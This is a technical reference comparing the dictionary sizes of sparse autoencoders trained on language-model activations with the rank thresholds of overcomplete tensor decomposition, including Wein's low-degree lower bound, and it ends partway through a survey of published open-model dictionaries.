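# Sparse autoencoder dictionary sizes compared with the rank limits of tensor decomposition

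## What is being compared, and why?

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, most of which are words or parts of words. For each token, the network keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The width of the model, written $d$, is the number of coordinates in the vector, roughly 4,000 to 12,000 in the models discussed here. An activation is the value of the vector for one token at one layer.

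Sparse autoencoders and tensor decomposition are two ways to split activations into parts that a person might understand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that researchers train on many activations. SAEs work at the scale of commercial models but come with few guarantees. Tensor decomposition is an older mathematical method backed by theorems, some of which limit how many parts it can recover. The largest SAEs now split activations into tens of millions of parts, which raises the question of whether the theorems cover that many.

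### Features, superposition and SAEs

Single coordinates of an activation are hard to interpret because one coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that the model uses a direction in activation space, called a feature, for each concept. When the text mentions a bridge, the activation shifts along the bridge direction, and the size of the shift is the feature's coefficient on that token. The assumption may not hold everywhere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes evidence that models arrange days and months on circles in a plane, although correlated one-dimensional features could also produce a circle.

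A space of $d$ dimensions can have at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. Mathematicians call such a set of directions overcomplete.

Shi and colleagues go through the smallest case in which features can outnumber dimensions, where two features share a single number. Feature A adds 1 to the number when present, and feature B subtracts 1. A positive number then means A and a negative number means B. This reading fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which is rare if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each is independently present on 1% of tokens, both are present on one token in ten thousand, and by the survey's formula a simple nonlinear readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout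 never recovers more than half.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives bounds under which the number of features that a layer can store in superposition grows exponentially with its width. The limits that matter for tensor decomposition are therefore on finding the features already stored, rather than on how many the residual stream can hold.

An SAE approximates each activation $x$ as

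$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, w_i .$$

Here $b$ is a fixed bias vector, each $w_i$ is a learned direction, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly direction $i$ is active on this token. Together, $f_i$ and $w_i$ make up a latent. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the activity of the latents low, so that nearly all the $f_i(x)$ are zero on any given token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

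The number of latents, $m$, is the dictionary size. Whoever trains the SAE picks it in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, simply set it to a chosen multiple of the width. So $m$ is a design decision and does not count anything inside the model. The literature blurs this. Templeton and colleagues call their latents "features", while *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) uses "dictionary size" for the number of true features that it assumes the model to have. (The letters are no more standard than the words: in the survey by Shi and colleagues, $d$ counts features and $m$ is the width.)

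Nobody has a general guarantee that the latents match the features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue that two training runs on the same data are likely to produce different dictionaries and different patterns of active latents, though they also cite work that found fairly stable dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report a synthetic test, where the true directions are known, in which an SAE explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true directions, and another set-up in which recovery was almost complete. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true directions, which is the reason to care about a method that provably finds them.

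### Why covariance cannot identify the directions

The obvious statistic to start from is the covariance matrix, the $d \times d$ table of second moments used in principal component analysis. Each entry is the product of two coordinates of the mean-subtracted activation, averaged over many tokens.

The covariance matrix does not determine the features. Put the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $W$, and suppose that the coefficients have mean zero, variance one and no correlation with each other, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) does in its analysis. The covariance of the activations is then $WW^\top$. Now take any rotation $R$ and replace $W$ with $WR$. Since $RR^\top$ is the identity,

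$$(WR)(WR)^\top = W R R^\top W^\top = WW^\top .$$

The covariance is the same even though the directions have changed. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (Rabanser, Shchur and Günnemann, 2017) illustrates it with Charles Spearman's 1904 attempt to explain students' test scores through two hidden kinds of intelligence. The table of scores can be factored into students' abilities and tests' requirements in many ways, and there is no basis in the scores for choosing one.

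A two-dimensional example, constructed for this reference, illustrates the problem. It has two independent features, each present on one token in five with coefficient 2.5 and otherwise having coefficient 0. The average coefficient is 0.5. After subtracting this average, each coefficient is 2 with probability 0.2 and −0.5 with probability 0.8, so it has mean 0, variance 1, and an average cube of $0.2 \times 8 - 0.8 \times 0.125 = 1.5$.

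Suppose one model uses the upright directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ for these features, and another uses the tilted directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the upright pair rotated by about 53 degrees. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two coordinates of the activation after subtracting the mean. The averages over tokens are as follows.

| Average of | Upright directions | Tilted directions |
|---|---|---|
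| $x_1^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1^3$ | 1.5 | −0.444 |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | 0 | 1.008 |
| $x_1x_2^2$ | 0 | 0.144 |
| $x_2^3$ | 1.5 | 1.092 |

The second moments agree exactly, but the third moments all differ. As a check on one entry, the tilted value for $x_1^2x_2$ is $1.5 \times (0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.6) = 1.5 \times 0.672 = 1.008$.

In this small example, subtracting the mean discarded a useful clue, since the upright model has mean activation $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the tilted one has $(-0.1, 0.7)$. But the mean is a single vector, so knowing it rules out few rotations in high dimensions. With 4,096 perpendicular features in 4,096 dimensions, a rotation has 8,386,560 free parameters, and knowing the mean removes 4,095 of them (this reference's own count, for coefficients with known, equal means).

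The covariance does not determine even the number of features. Three directions of length 1 in the plane, at 120 degrees to each other, give a covariance of 1.5 times the identity, and so do two perpendicular directions of length 1.22.

The third moments help only because the coefficients are skewed, meaning that most are a little below average and a few are far above it. Coefficients that follow a bell curve have third moments of zero whichever way the directions point. Features that are usually absent and sometimes strongly present are skewed almost by definition, so third moments are reasonable to try. However, *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) argues that a table of third moments isn't needed to solve the rotation problem, because the principal components of the data keep the higher-order properties of the hidden variables, even though the covariance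 matrix alone does not.

### Moment tensors, rank-one terms and rank

A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. The moment tensor of order $k$ holds the averages, over all tokens, of all products of $k$ activation coordinates, so for order 3 its entries are

$$T_{ijl} = \text{average of } x_i x_j x_l .$$

The last four rows of the table above are the distinct entries of an order-3 moment tensor for $d = 2$.

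The simplest tensors are built from a single vector $v$. The table with entries $v_i v_j v_l$ is called a rank-one term and written $v^{\otimes 3}$. The upright model's tensor is the sum of two such terms, $1.5\,(1,0)^{\otimes 3} + 1.5\,(0,1)^{\otimes 3}$, and the tilted model's tensor is the same sum with the tilted vectors. Each feature contributes one term, whose vector is the feature's direction.

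A decomposition of a tensor is a list of rank-one terms that add up to it, and the tensor's rank $r$ is the smallest number of terms that suffices. In *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials*, Wein (2022) defines the problem as recovering the vectors $a_1, \dots, a_r$ from the tensor $T = \sum_{j=1}^{r} a_j^{\otimes k}$. Wein lists dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, among the uses of tensor decomposition.

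Rabanser and colleagues call a decomposition unique when only one set of rank-one terms produces the tensor, apart from reordering and rescaling. They stress that tensor decompositions are unique under much milder conditions than matrix decompositions. For perpendicular directions like those in the example, *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) states that the order-3 decomposition is unique under a mild condition. The third moments of the upright model are therefore enough to recover its two directions and rule out the tilted ones.

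Rank also behaves differently for tensors and matrices when features outnumber dimensions. A $d \times d$ matrix has rank at most $d$. Shi and colleagues note that principal component analysis and its conventional relatives return at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions, and this rank limit is one way to see why. A tensor of order 3 or more can have rank well above $d$, so its decomposition can in principle include an overcomplete set of directions.

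Third moments can identify only a limited number of directions. In the example of three directions at 120 degrees in the plane, the three unknown vectors have two coordinates each, which makes six unknown numbers, but the order-3 moment tensor has only four distinct entries. Infinitely many other triples of vectors produce the same four entries, so no algorithm can recover the true triple from the third moments alone.

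### The comparison

Suppose that each of a model's features contributed one rank-one term to a moment tensor, as in the example. The number of features would then be the tensor's rank, so any limit on the rank would also limit how many features anyone could recover from those moments. The uniqueness limit is the rank up to which only one decomposition exists. The efficient limit is the rank up to which a known algorithm can find the decomposition in time polynomial in $d$. For random directions, Wein puts the efficient limit near $d^{3/2}$ for third moments and near $d^2$ for fourth moments, with the uniqueness limit higher in both cases. This report compares the dictionary size $m$ with these limits.

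SAE training fits activations one at a time and never forms a moment tensor. It directly uses the fact that few latents are active on any single token, which an average over all tokens reflects only indirectly. An SAE with far more than $d^{3/2}$ latents therefore does not contradict the tensor decomposition theorems. Those theorems are not evidence that its latents are spurious, or that a small dictionary is better.

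The comparison tests whether known tensor decomposition algorithms, given perfect moments, could recover as many directions as a published SAE dictionary contains. It assumes that every latent is a true feature. If the algorithms could recover that many, then at least in principle the SAE can be checked against a method with a guarantee. If not, a guarantee for dictionaries of that size has to rest on something other than these algorithms, perhaps on the sparsity of individual tokens or on special structure in the directions. The dictionary size $m$ is only a stand-in for the number of features. It may be too high, since an SAE can split one feature into several latents, or too low, since Templeton and colleagues describe even their own set as incomplete.

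A literature search up to October 2026 found no published work that makes this comparison explicitly, though one may exist. The closest work it found is *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (2025). According to Shi and colleagues, that work recovers overcomplete directions with a guarantee, but its algorithm chooses its own inputs and receives noisy outputs, whereas a dictionary method can usually use only the activations it is given. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) surveys the use of moments and tensors to recover the weights of small networks, rather than the directions in a language model's activations.

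Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals in a mixture, is the closest thing to a moment method that researchers have tried on activations. It provably recovers the features if they are independent and mix linearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that early attempts showed no gain in interpretability over SAEs. It adds that Liu and Han reached performance comparable to SAEs in 2026 and suggested that unsuitable implementations may explain the earlier results. But the classical form of the method assumes as many signals as dimensions, so its guarantee covers at most $d$ features, whereas superposition involves more than $d$.

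## Where do the thresholds d^{3/2} and d^2 come from?

Both thresholds apply to tensors built from random directions, each drawn independently and uniformly. In thousands of dimensions, two such directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$. At order 3, known efficient algorithms recover far fewer directions when the directions lack this property. This section also assumes that the algorithm receives the tensor itself, not an estimate from a sample of tokens.

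### A heuristic for both limits

The derivation below is this reference's own heuristic, not a proof. It uses known results about a simpler problem and gives the right exponents.

Let $T = \sum_{j=1}^{r} a_j^{\otimes 3}$, where the $a_j$ are independent random unit vectors in $\mathbb{R}^d$. If we want to recover $a_1$ alone, $a_1^{\otimes 3}$ is the signal and the other $r-1$ terms are noise. A coordinate of a random unit vector has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$. An entry of $a_j^{\otimes 3}$ is a product of three coordinates, so it has a random sign, a typical size of $1/d^{3/2}$, and a variance of about $1/d^3$. The variances of independent terms add, so the noise in each entry of $T$ has a variance of about $r/d^3$ and a typical size of $\sqrt r / d^{3/2}$.

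Now pretend that this clutter is independent Gaussian noise. The task becomes a well-studied one called tensor principal component analysis (tensor PCA): find a unit vector $x$, given

$$Y = \lambda\, x^{\otimes 3} + Z ,$$

where the entries of $Z$ are independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The number $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal in multiples of the entry noise. In the decomposition problem the signal has strength 1 and the entry noise is $\sqrt r/d^{3/2}$, so $\lambda = d^{3/2}/\sqrt r$. The signal gets weaker as the number of terms grows.

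With unlimited computing time, one could try every direction $u$ and compute the score $\sum Y_{ijl}\,u_i u_j u_l$. The true direction scores about $\lambda$, and an unrelated direction typically scores about 0, give or take 1. But the number of clearly different directions in $d$ dimensions grows exponentially with $d$, and the largest of $N$ Gaussian draws is about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, so the highest score among the wrong directions is about $\sqrt d$. The search succeeds once $\lambda$ exceeds $\sqrt d$, up to a constant factor.

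A fast method cannot try exponentially many directions. A simple alternative is to arrange $Y$ as a matrix $M$ with $d$ rows and $d^2$ columns and compute $MM^\top$. Noise alone gives this $d \times d$ matrix eigenvalues between roughly $d^2 - 2d^{3/2}$ and $d^2 + 2d^{3/2}$, and the signal adds $\lambda^2$ along the direction $x$. The signal becomes visible when $\lambda^2$ exceeds about $d^{3/2}$, or equivalently when $\lambda$ exceeds about $d^{3/4}$. Wein reports that the best known polynomial-time algorithms for tensor PCA need the same signal strength, and that matching lower bounds exist for two broad families of algorithms. *Average-Case Reductions for k-XOR and Tensor PCA* (2026) lists gradient descent among the popular methods that fall short of the best efficient algorithms.

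Putting $\lambda = d^{3/2}/\sqrt r$ into the two conditions gives both thresholds:

$$\frac{d^{3/2}}{\sqrt r} > d^{3/4} \iff r < d^{3/2}, \qquad\qquad \frac{d^{3/2}}{\sqrt r} > d^{1/2} \iff r < d^{2}.$$

For a width of 4,096, the efficient method needs a signal 512 times the entry noise, and the signal is that strong up to $r = 262{,}144$. Exhaustive search needs a signal only 64 times the entry noise, so it works up to $r = 16{,}777{,}216$. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

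The weak step is treating the other terms as noise. They have the same form as the signal, and they are far from independent across entries. At width 4,096 and $r = 262{,}144$, about 1.1 billion random numbers determine all 11.5 billion distinct entries of the tensor. An algorithm might exploit that redundancy to get past $d^{3/2}$. None has yet, and Wein's lower bound, described below, is the main evidence that none will.

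### The two meanings of d^2

The same heuristic works for a tensor of any order $k$. The entry noise becomes $\sqrt r/d^{k/2}$. The efficient methods need $\lambda$ above $d^{k/4}$, the figure that Wein gives for tensor PCA of order $k$, while exhaustive search still needs only $\sqrt d$. The limits come out as $r < d^{k/2}$ for efficient methods and $r < d^{k-1}$ in principle. (At even orders some entries of the clutter do not average to zero, because they contain only squares. Their average is known in advance, so one can subtract it.)

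| Order | Efficient limit by the heuristic | Limit in principle by the heuristic | Reached by a known polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $d^{3/2}$ | $d^2$ | $d^{3/2}$, up to logarithmic factors |
| 4 | $d^2$ | $d^3$ | $d^2$, up to a constant factor |
| 5 | $d^{5/2}$ | $d^4$ | $d^2$ |

The uniqueness limit for third moments is on the scale of $d^2$, which is also the efficient limit for fourth moments. The uniqueness limit for fourth moments is near $d^3$. Known algorithms might therefore be able to recover a dictionary with somewhat fewer than $d^2$ latents from fourth moments but not from third moments.

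The last column comes from Wein's 2022 account of the literature. Higher moments do not automatically help. Wein expects $d^{k/2}$ to be achievable at every order $k$, but the polynomial-time algorithms published by then reached only $d^2$ at order 5, no better than at order 4.

### The exact count for third moments

For order 3 the uniqueness limit is known much more precisely than "about $d^2$". The reasoning extends the previous section's count of unknowns from the plane to $d$ dimensions. There, $r$ directions with their coefficients have $rd$ unknowns, and a symmetric order-3 tensor has $d(d+1)(d+2)/6$ distinct entries. The unknowns outnumber the entries once

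$$r > \frac{(d+1)(d+2)}{6} \approx \frac{d^2}{6}.$$

Counting unknowns shows that uniqueness must fail above this number, but not that it holds below it, since equations can be redundant. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015) proved in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank* that a general symmetric tensor whose rank is strictly below the count has exactly one decomposition, with three exceptions across all orders from 3 upward. The only exception of order 3 has nine terms in six dimensions, where the count is 9.33 and there are exactly two decompositions. They found this case unexpectedly through a computer check on random points, and later learned that Ranestad and Voisin had already proved it.

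Their theorem is about complex numbers, while activations are real. *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms* (2016) states the result for both, and says that several decompositions are expected at ranks equal to or above the count. When the count is a whole number and the rank equals it, uniqueness holds in only three classical cases, a result that *The Hitchhiker guide to: Secant Varieties and Tensor Decomposition* (2018) credits to Galuppi and Mella.

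At width 4,096 the count is 2,798,251, so third moments can determine at most that many directions, about a sixth of $d^2$ (16.8 million). No algorithm can determine more from third moments alone, because above the count the same tensor has other decompositions that fit it equally well.

"General" in these theorems means "outside a set of measure zero". Directions whose coordinates are independent Gaussians avoid such a set with probability one, so the count applies to them. It does not automatically apply to vectors whose coordinates are each $+1$ or $-1$, because these form a finite set, which has measure zero. For random components, Wein cites a separate result that puts the uniqueness limit at a constant times $d^2$.

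*Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) gives a simple argument for a cruder limit on tensors without symmetry. A $d \times d \times d$ tensor is a stack of $d$ matrices, each of rank at most $d$, so its rank is at most $d^2$. A tensor built from more than $d^2$ terms therefore always has a shorter decomposition, and a search for the shortest one would not recover the original terms.

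### How algorithms reach d^{3/2}

The classical algorithm, usually attributed to Jennrich, handles up to $d$ linearly independent directions. Pick a random vector $g$ and use it to average the $d$ slices of the tensor into a single matrix:

$$M_g = \sum_{j} \langle g, a_j\rangle\, a_j a_j^\top = A D_g A^\top .$$

Here $A$ has the directions as its columns and $D_g$ is a diagonal matrix of the inner products $\langle g, a_j \rangle$. Do the same with a second random vector $h$. With $d$ directions, $A$ is invertible and

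$$M_g M_h^{-1} = A\, D_g D_h^{-1} A^{-1},$$

so the eigenvectors of this product are the directions themselves. The rotation problem disappears because two different matrices share the same $A$. But a $d \times d$ matrix has at most $d$ independent eigenvectors, and that puts an overcomplete set out of reach.

The way to get past $d$ is to find a bigger matrix. An order-4 tensor can be rearranged into a $d^2 \times d^2$ matrix, in which each direction $a_j$ appears as the vector $a_j \otimes a_j$ of length $d^2$. On the order of $d^2$ vectors of this kind can be linearly independent, which is why order 4 has efficient algorithms up to a constant times $d^2$. Ge and Ma (2015) point out in *Decomposing Overcomplete 3rd Order Tensors using Sum-of-Squares Algorithms* that an order-3 tensor can only be rearranged into a $d \times d^2$ matrix, whose rank cannot exceed $d$. The three algorithms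 below all get around this by building something of higher order from the order-3 tensor.

Ge and Ma started from the polynomial

$$T(x,x,x) = \sum_{j} \langle a_j, x\rangle^3 .$$

They showed that for random directions, when $r$ is below $d^{3/2}$ by a logarithmic factor, its largest value over unit vectors is close to 1, and $x$ gets near this value only when it is close to one of the $a_j$. Decomposition therefore reduces to maximising a cubic polynomial on a sphere. That problem is intractable in general, so Ge and Ma relaxed it with the sum-of-squares method. The relaxation looks for a table of supposed averages of all products of up to twelve coordinates of $x$, rather than for $x$ itself. The table must obey the linear rules that real averages obey and give every squared polynomial a nonnegative average. Convex optimisation finds the best such table in polynomial time. The table need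 not come from any real distribution, so the relaxed maximum could in principle be far above 1, which would make it useless.

Ge and Ma proved that it is not, and their proof is where $d^{3/2}$ enters rigorously. Write $c_j$ for the inner product of $a_j$ with $x$, and $g_{ij}$ for the inner product of $a_i$ with $a_j$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$T(x,x,x)^2 \;\le\; \sum_j c_j^4 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} g_{ij}\, c_i^2 c_j^2 .$$

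The right-hand side has degree 4, so it can be represented by a square matrix. The sum over pairs $i \ne j$ is interference between different directions. Its matrix has norm about $r/d^{3/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, and the relaxed maximum stays near 1 while this norm is small. The slowest step is the last, which extracts a direction from the table of averages. It took quasi-polynomial time, $d^{O(\log d)}$, which grows faster than any fixed power of $d$.

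Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, reduced the running time to a polynomial. Their relaxation finds plausible higher-order moments consistent with the given third moments, then runs Jennrich's algorithm on those higher moments, which can accommodate more than $d$ directions. To make this work, they added a constraint that keeps the supposed distribution spread out, like the true one, which puts equal weight on every $a_j$. Their guarantee weakens as $r$ approaches $d^{3/2}$ because the bound on the squared error contains a positive power of $r/d^{3/2}$. They also consider extra Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ in each entry. The noise norm that matters for the relaxation is about $\sigma d^{3/4}$, compared with about $\sigma d$ for the lopsided $d \times d^2$ matrix. The same factor of $d^{3/4}$ appeared in the heuristic.

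The sum-of-squares method runs in polynomial time but is far from practical. In *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition*, Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2022) put its running time at $(rd)^C$ with $C$ at least 12, and call it virtually impossible to use. Hopkins, Schramm, Shi and Steurer published a faster algorithm in 2016 that used only ordinary linear algebra, but it worked only up to rank $d^{4/3}$. Ding and colleagues also used linear algebra and raised the limit back to $d^{3/2}$.

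Their starting point was the reason for the earlier stop at $d^{4/3}$. Both methods build a $d^2 \times d^2$ matrix out of copies of $T$, and in both the unwanted part is a sum over pairs of different directions. In the 2016 algorithm the coefficient of each pair was about $\sqrt r/d$, and the noise had norm $r^{3/2}/d^2$, which passes 1 at $r = d^{4/3}$. Ding and colleagues combined two copies of $T$ differently, to get

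$$\sum_{i,j} \cos\theta_{ij}\; v_{ij} v_{ij}^\top ,$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $a_i$ and $a_j$, and $v_{ij}$ is the vector $a_i \otimes a_j$ of length $d^2$.

The coefficient of a pair is now the cosine between two random directions, about $1/\sqrt d$, which is smaller than $\sqrt r/d$ whenever $r$ exceeds $d$. The noise norm falls to about $r/d^{3/2}$, and this noise is the same interference that Ge and Ma had to control.

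This matrix contains the signal, but it is hard to extract a single direction from it because every $a_j \otimes a_j$ has about the same weight. The usual way to break the tie is with a random vector, as in Jennrich's algorithm, but that would shrink the matrix back to rank $d$. So Ding and colleagues combine four copies of $T$ into an order-6 tensor, which makes a $d^3 \times d^3$ matrix with the same ratio of signal to noise. They keep its $r$ leading eigenvectors and limit the norm of certain rearrangements before applying the random vector. This leaves a $d^2 \times d^2$ matrix from which they can approximately recover some of the directions. The algorithm refines these by repeated multiplication with $T$, subtracts them, and starts again on the rest.

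The total running time is $O(d^{6.05})$, roughly the square of the number of entries in the tensor. Each recovered direction has an error of about $\sqrt r/d$, up to logarithmic factors. At the threshold $r = d^{3/2}$, even the guaranteed directions would have an error of about $d^{-1/4}$, which is one eighth of the direction's length at width 4,096 (this reference's own substitution, ignoring logarithmic factors).

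### Wein's lower bound

Three quite different algorithms stop at the same rank, which suggests a real barrier, though it might also mean that their designers share the same ideas. Until Wein's 2022 paper, no result of any kind showed that random tensors of rank above $d^{3/2}$ are hard to decompose.

Wein's theorem is about algorithms that are low-degree polynomials in the entries of the tensor, meaning that the output is a sum of products of at most $D$ entries each. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, a survey of the approach, explains how this class covers the standard method of computing a matrix's leading eigenvector. Suppose that one eigenvalue is $1+\epsilon$ and the other $n-1$ lie between $-1$ and $1$. Raising the matrix to the power $p$ raises each eigenvalue to that power, and once $(1+\epsilon)^p$ exceeds $n$, the leading eigenvalue is larger than all the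 others combined. This takes a power of about $\log n/\epsilon$, and each entry of a matrix power is a polynomial in the original entries. Polynomials of logarithmic degree can therefore approximate most spectral methods and many other iterative algorithms.

The problem needed one adjustment. If all $r$ directions have equal standing, a polynomial that outputs one vector has no way of choosing between them. Wein therefore made one component slightly larger,

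$$T = (1+\delta)\,a_1^{\otimes 3} + \sum_{j=2}^{r} a_j^{\otimes 3},$$

and asked for $a_1$. The vectors are random corners of a hypercube, so every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Success means a small mean squared error in estimating a coordinate of $a_1$. Always guessing 0 gives an error of exactly 1.

Let $r$ grow as a power $d^\alpha$ of the width. Wein proved two statements:

- If $\alpha < 3/2$, a polynomial whose degree is a constant times $\log d$ achieves an error that tends to 0.
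- If $\alpha > 3/2$, every polynomial of degree up to $d^c$, for some constant $c > 0$, has an error that tends to 1, so it does no better than guessing 0.

For tensors of order $k$, the threshold is $d^{k/2}$, which matches the heuristic. The required degree jumps sharply at the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, an algorithm of degree $D$ takes time about $e^{D}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so a required degree above $d^c$ suggests exponential time. The lower bound also holds when the algorithm is given the tensors of every order up to $k$ and all the coefficients, so adding the mean and covariance of the activations to the third moments would not move the threshold in this model.

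Nearly all earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind come from comparing planted data, which has a hidden structure, with null data, which is pure noise. One proves that no algorithm in the class can tell the two apart. Finding the structure must be at least as hard, because an algorithm that could find it could also detect it. This method works well for tensor PCA, but it cannot work for tensor decomposition because, as Wein shows, a degree-4 polynomial already distinguishes a rank-$r$ tensor from Gaussian noise whenever $r$ is well below $d^3$.

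This reference's own calculation shows how such a test can work. It multiplies the four entries $T_{123}$, $T_{145}$, $T_{246}$ and $T_{356}$, where 1 to 6 stand for six different indices and each index appears exactly twice. Within a single component every coordinate is squared, so the product is 1. The $r$ components together give the product an average of about $r$, while independent noise would give an average of 0. A single product is too noisy to use, since each entry has a typical size of $\sqrt r$ and four of them multiply to about $r^2$. But summing over the roughly $d^6$ choices of indices raises the average to about $r d^6$ and the fluctuations only to about $r^2 d^3$, so the test works while $r$ is below $d^3$.

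The terms that the heuristic treated as noise are thus easy to distinguish from noise, but low-degree polynomials cannot use the difference to find $a_1$. Wein needed a new argument to prove this. Any polynomial in the tensor entries is also a polynomial in the underlying $\pm 1$ coordinates of the vectors. Products of different sets of those coordinates are uncorrelated, so the polynomial's mean square is the sum of its squared coefficients when it is written in those coordinates. Wein found a way to recover the original coefficients from these, and used it to bound how strongly any low-degree polynomial can correlate with $a_1$.

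### How much the lower bound supports

The theorem rules out only one class of algorithms, so a polynomial-time algorithm outside that class could still exist. The best-known case where this happens involves random equations in $n$ unknown bits, each specifying whether the sum of three of the bits is even or odd. The task is to tell whether the equations have a common solution or random right-hand sides. Low-degree polynomials fail until there are about $n^{3/2}$ equations, but Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving linear equations, succeeds with slightly more than $n$. In his survey, Wein calls Gaussian elimination brittle because it breaks down when a small fraction of the equations are wrong. With such errors, researchers believe $n^{3/2}$ is the true limit for fast algorithms.

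Wein's model also has a brittle shortcut, which he credits Bruce Hajek with pointing out. If $\delta = 0.1$, every entry of the tensor is a whole number plus or minus $0.1$, and the sign of that fraction reveals the corresponding entry of $a_1^{\otimes 3}$, whatever the rank $r$. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation somewhat above 1 to each entry prevents this, and that noise is small compared with the entries, whose typical size is $\sqrt r$. Wein therefore claims evidence of hardness only for noisy tensors. This restriction matters little for the present comparison, because a moment tensor estimated from a finite number of tokens is always noisy.

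In the standard problem, all coefficients are equal. Wein's theorem bears on a variant in which they may take any values between $1$ and $1+\delta$, since an algorithm that decomposed all such tensors could also find the largest component. He leaves the standard problem open and suggests approaching it through the problem of distinguishing rank $r$ from rank $r+1$. The variant is arguably more relevant to language models, because there is no reason for different features to have equal third moments.

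A more important limitation for this comparison is that the threshold describes growth rates. Wein also gives explicit bounds, but by this reference's own calculation they establish little at a width of 4,096. At order 3, the lower bound applies once $r$ is at least $513\,D^7 d^{3/2}$. Even for polynomials of degree 1, that is about 134 million components, far beyond the 2.8 million where uniqueness ends. The guarantee of success carries a factor of $D^{-81}$ with $D$ at least 25, so at this width it covers less than one component. The constants are probably artefacts of the proofs, and practical algorithms may behave much more like the clean formula. But no theorem makes 262,144 a sharp boundary at width 4,096, so the theory does not separate a dictionary two or three times larger or smaller than $d^{3/2}$ from one at the threshold.

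The broader case for inferring hardness from low-degree bounds has also weakened since 2022. In 2018, Samuel Hopkins conjectured that, for a certain class of symmetric, noise-tolerant detection problems, if low-degree polynomials fail, then so does every polynomial-time algorithm. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted this with a construction based on an error-correcting code. Judging by its title, *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) gives a further refutation.

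Refuting Hopkins' conjecture does not in itself give a faster way to decompose tensors. The conjecture was about detection rather than the recovery of components, and according to Wein's survey nobody has yet formulated a precise conjecture for recovery problems. The remaining evidence is that in dozens of problems listed in the survey, including tensor decomposition, the best known algorithms stop working where low-degree polynomials do. Tensor decomposition is on the list partly because nobody has found a better algorithm, so its inclusion adds no evidence beyond those failed attempts. The other problems are stronger evidence, particularly those such as planted clique, where decades of attempts have not beaten the predicted limit.

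A literature search up to October 2026 found no newer lower bound for tensor decomposition with random components. Recent work has focused on related problems. *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA* (2026) proves that polynomials of degree up to a small power of the problem size fail at recovery below certain thresholds, and describes the correct general form of the low-degree conjecture as an open problem. Kothari and two coauthors, including Wein, wrote in 2024 that $d^{k/2}$ is likely to be the fundamental limit for efficient algorithms on random components, citing Wein's 2022 theorem as the evidence.

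## Are published dictionaries larger than the thresholds?

About three quarters of the SAEs released for open models have fewer than $d^{3/2}$ latents. The rest have more, and a dictionary of a million latents for one very small model exceeds even $d^2$. The largest dictionaries were trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the widths of these models, but the largest dictionary for each exceeds $d^{3/2}$ at any plausible width.

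In these statements, every latent counts as a feature, although some latents never activate and the models contain knowledge for which nobody has found a latent.

### Open models

Four public suites of SAEs supply most of the data. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained SAEs on every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries 8 and 32 times the model's width. These dictionaries have 32,768 and 131,072 latents, so the model's width is 4,096. *Less is Enough* (2026) gives the same width for the instruction-tuned version. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists widths from 2,048 to 5,120 for its seven models, and dictionaries of 32,768 to 131,072 latents.

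Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents for the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 73,728 latents on the smaller model and report that this is 32 times the model's width, so the width is 2,304. For the larger model, a comparison table by He and colleagues lists dictionaries 4.6 and 36.6 times the width, which is consistent with a width of 3,584.

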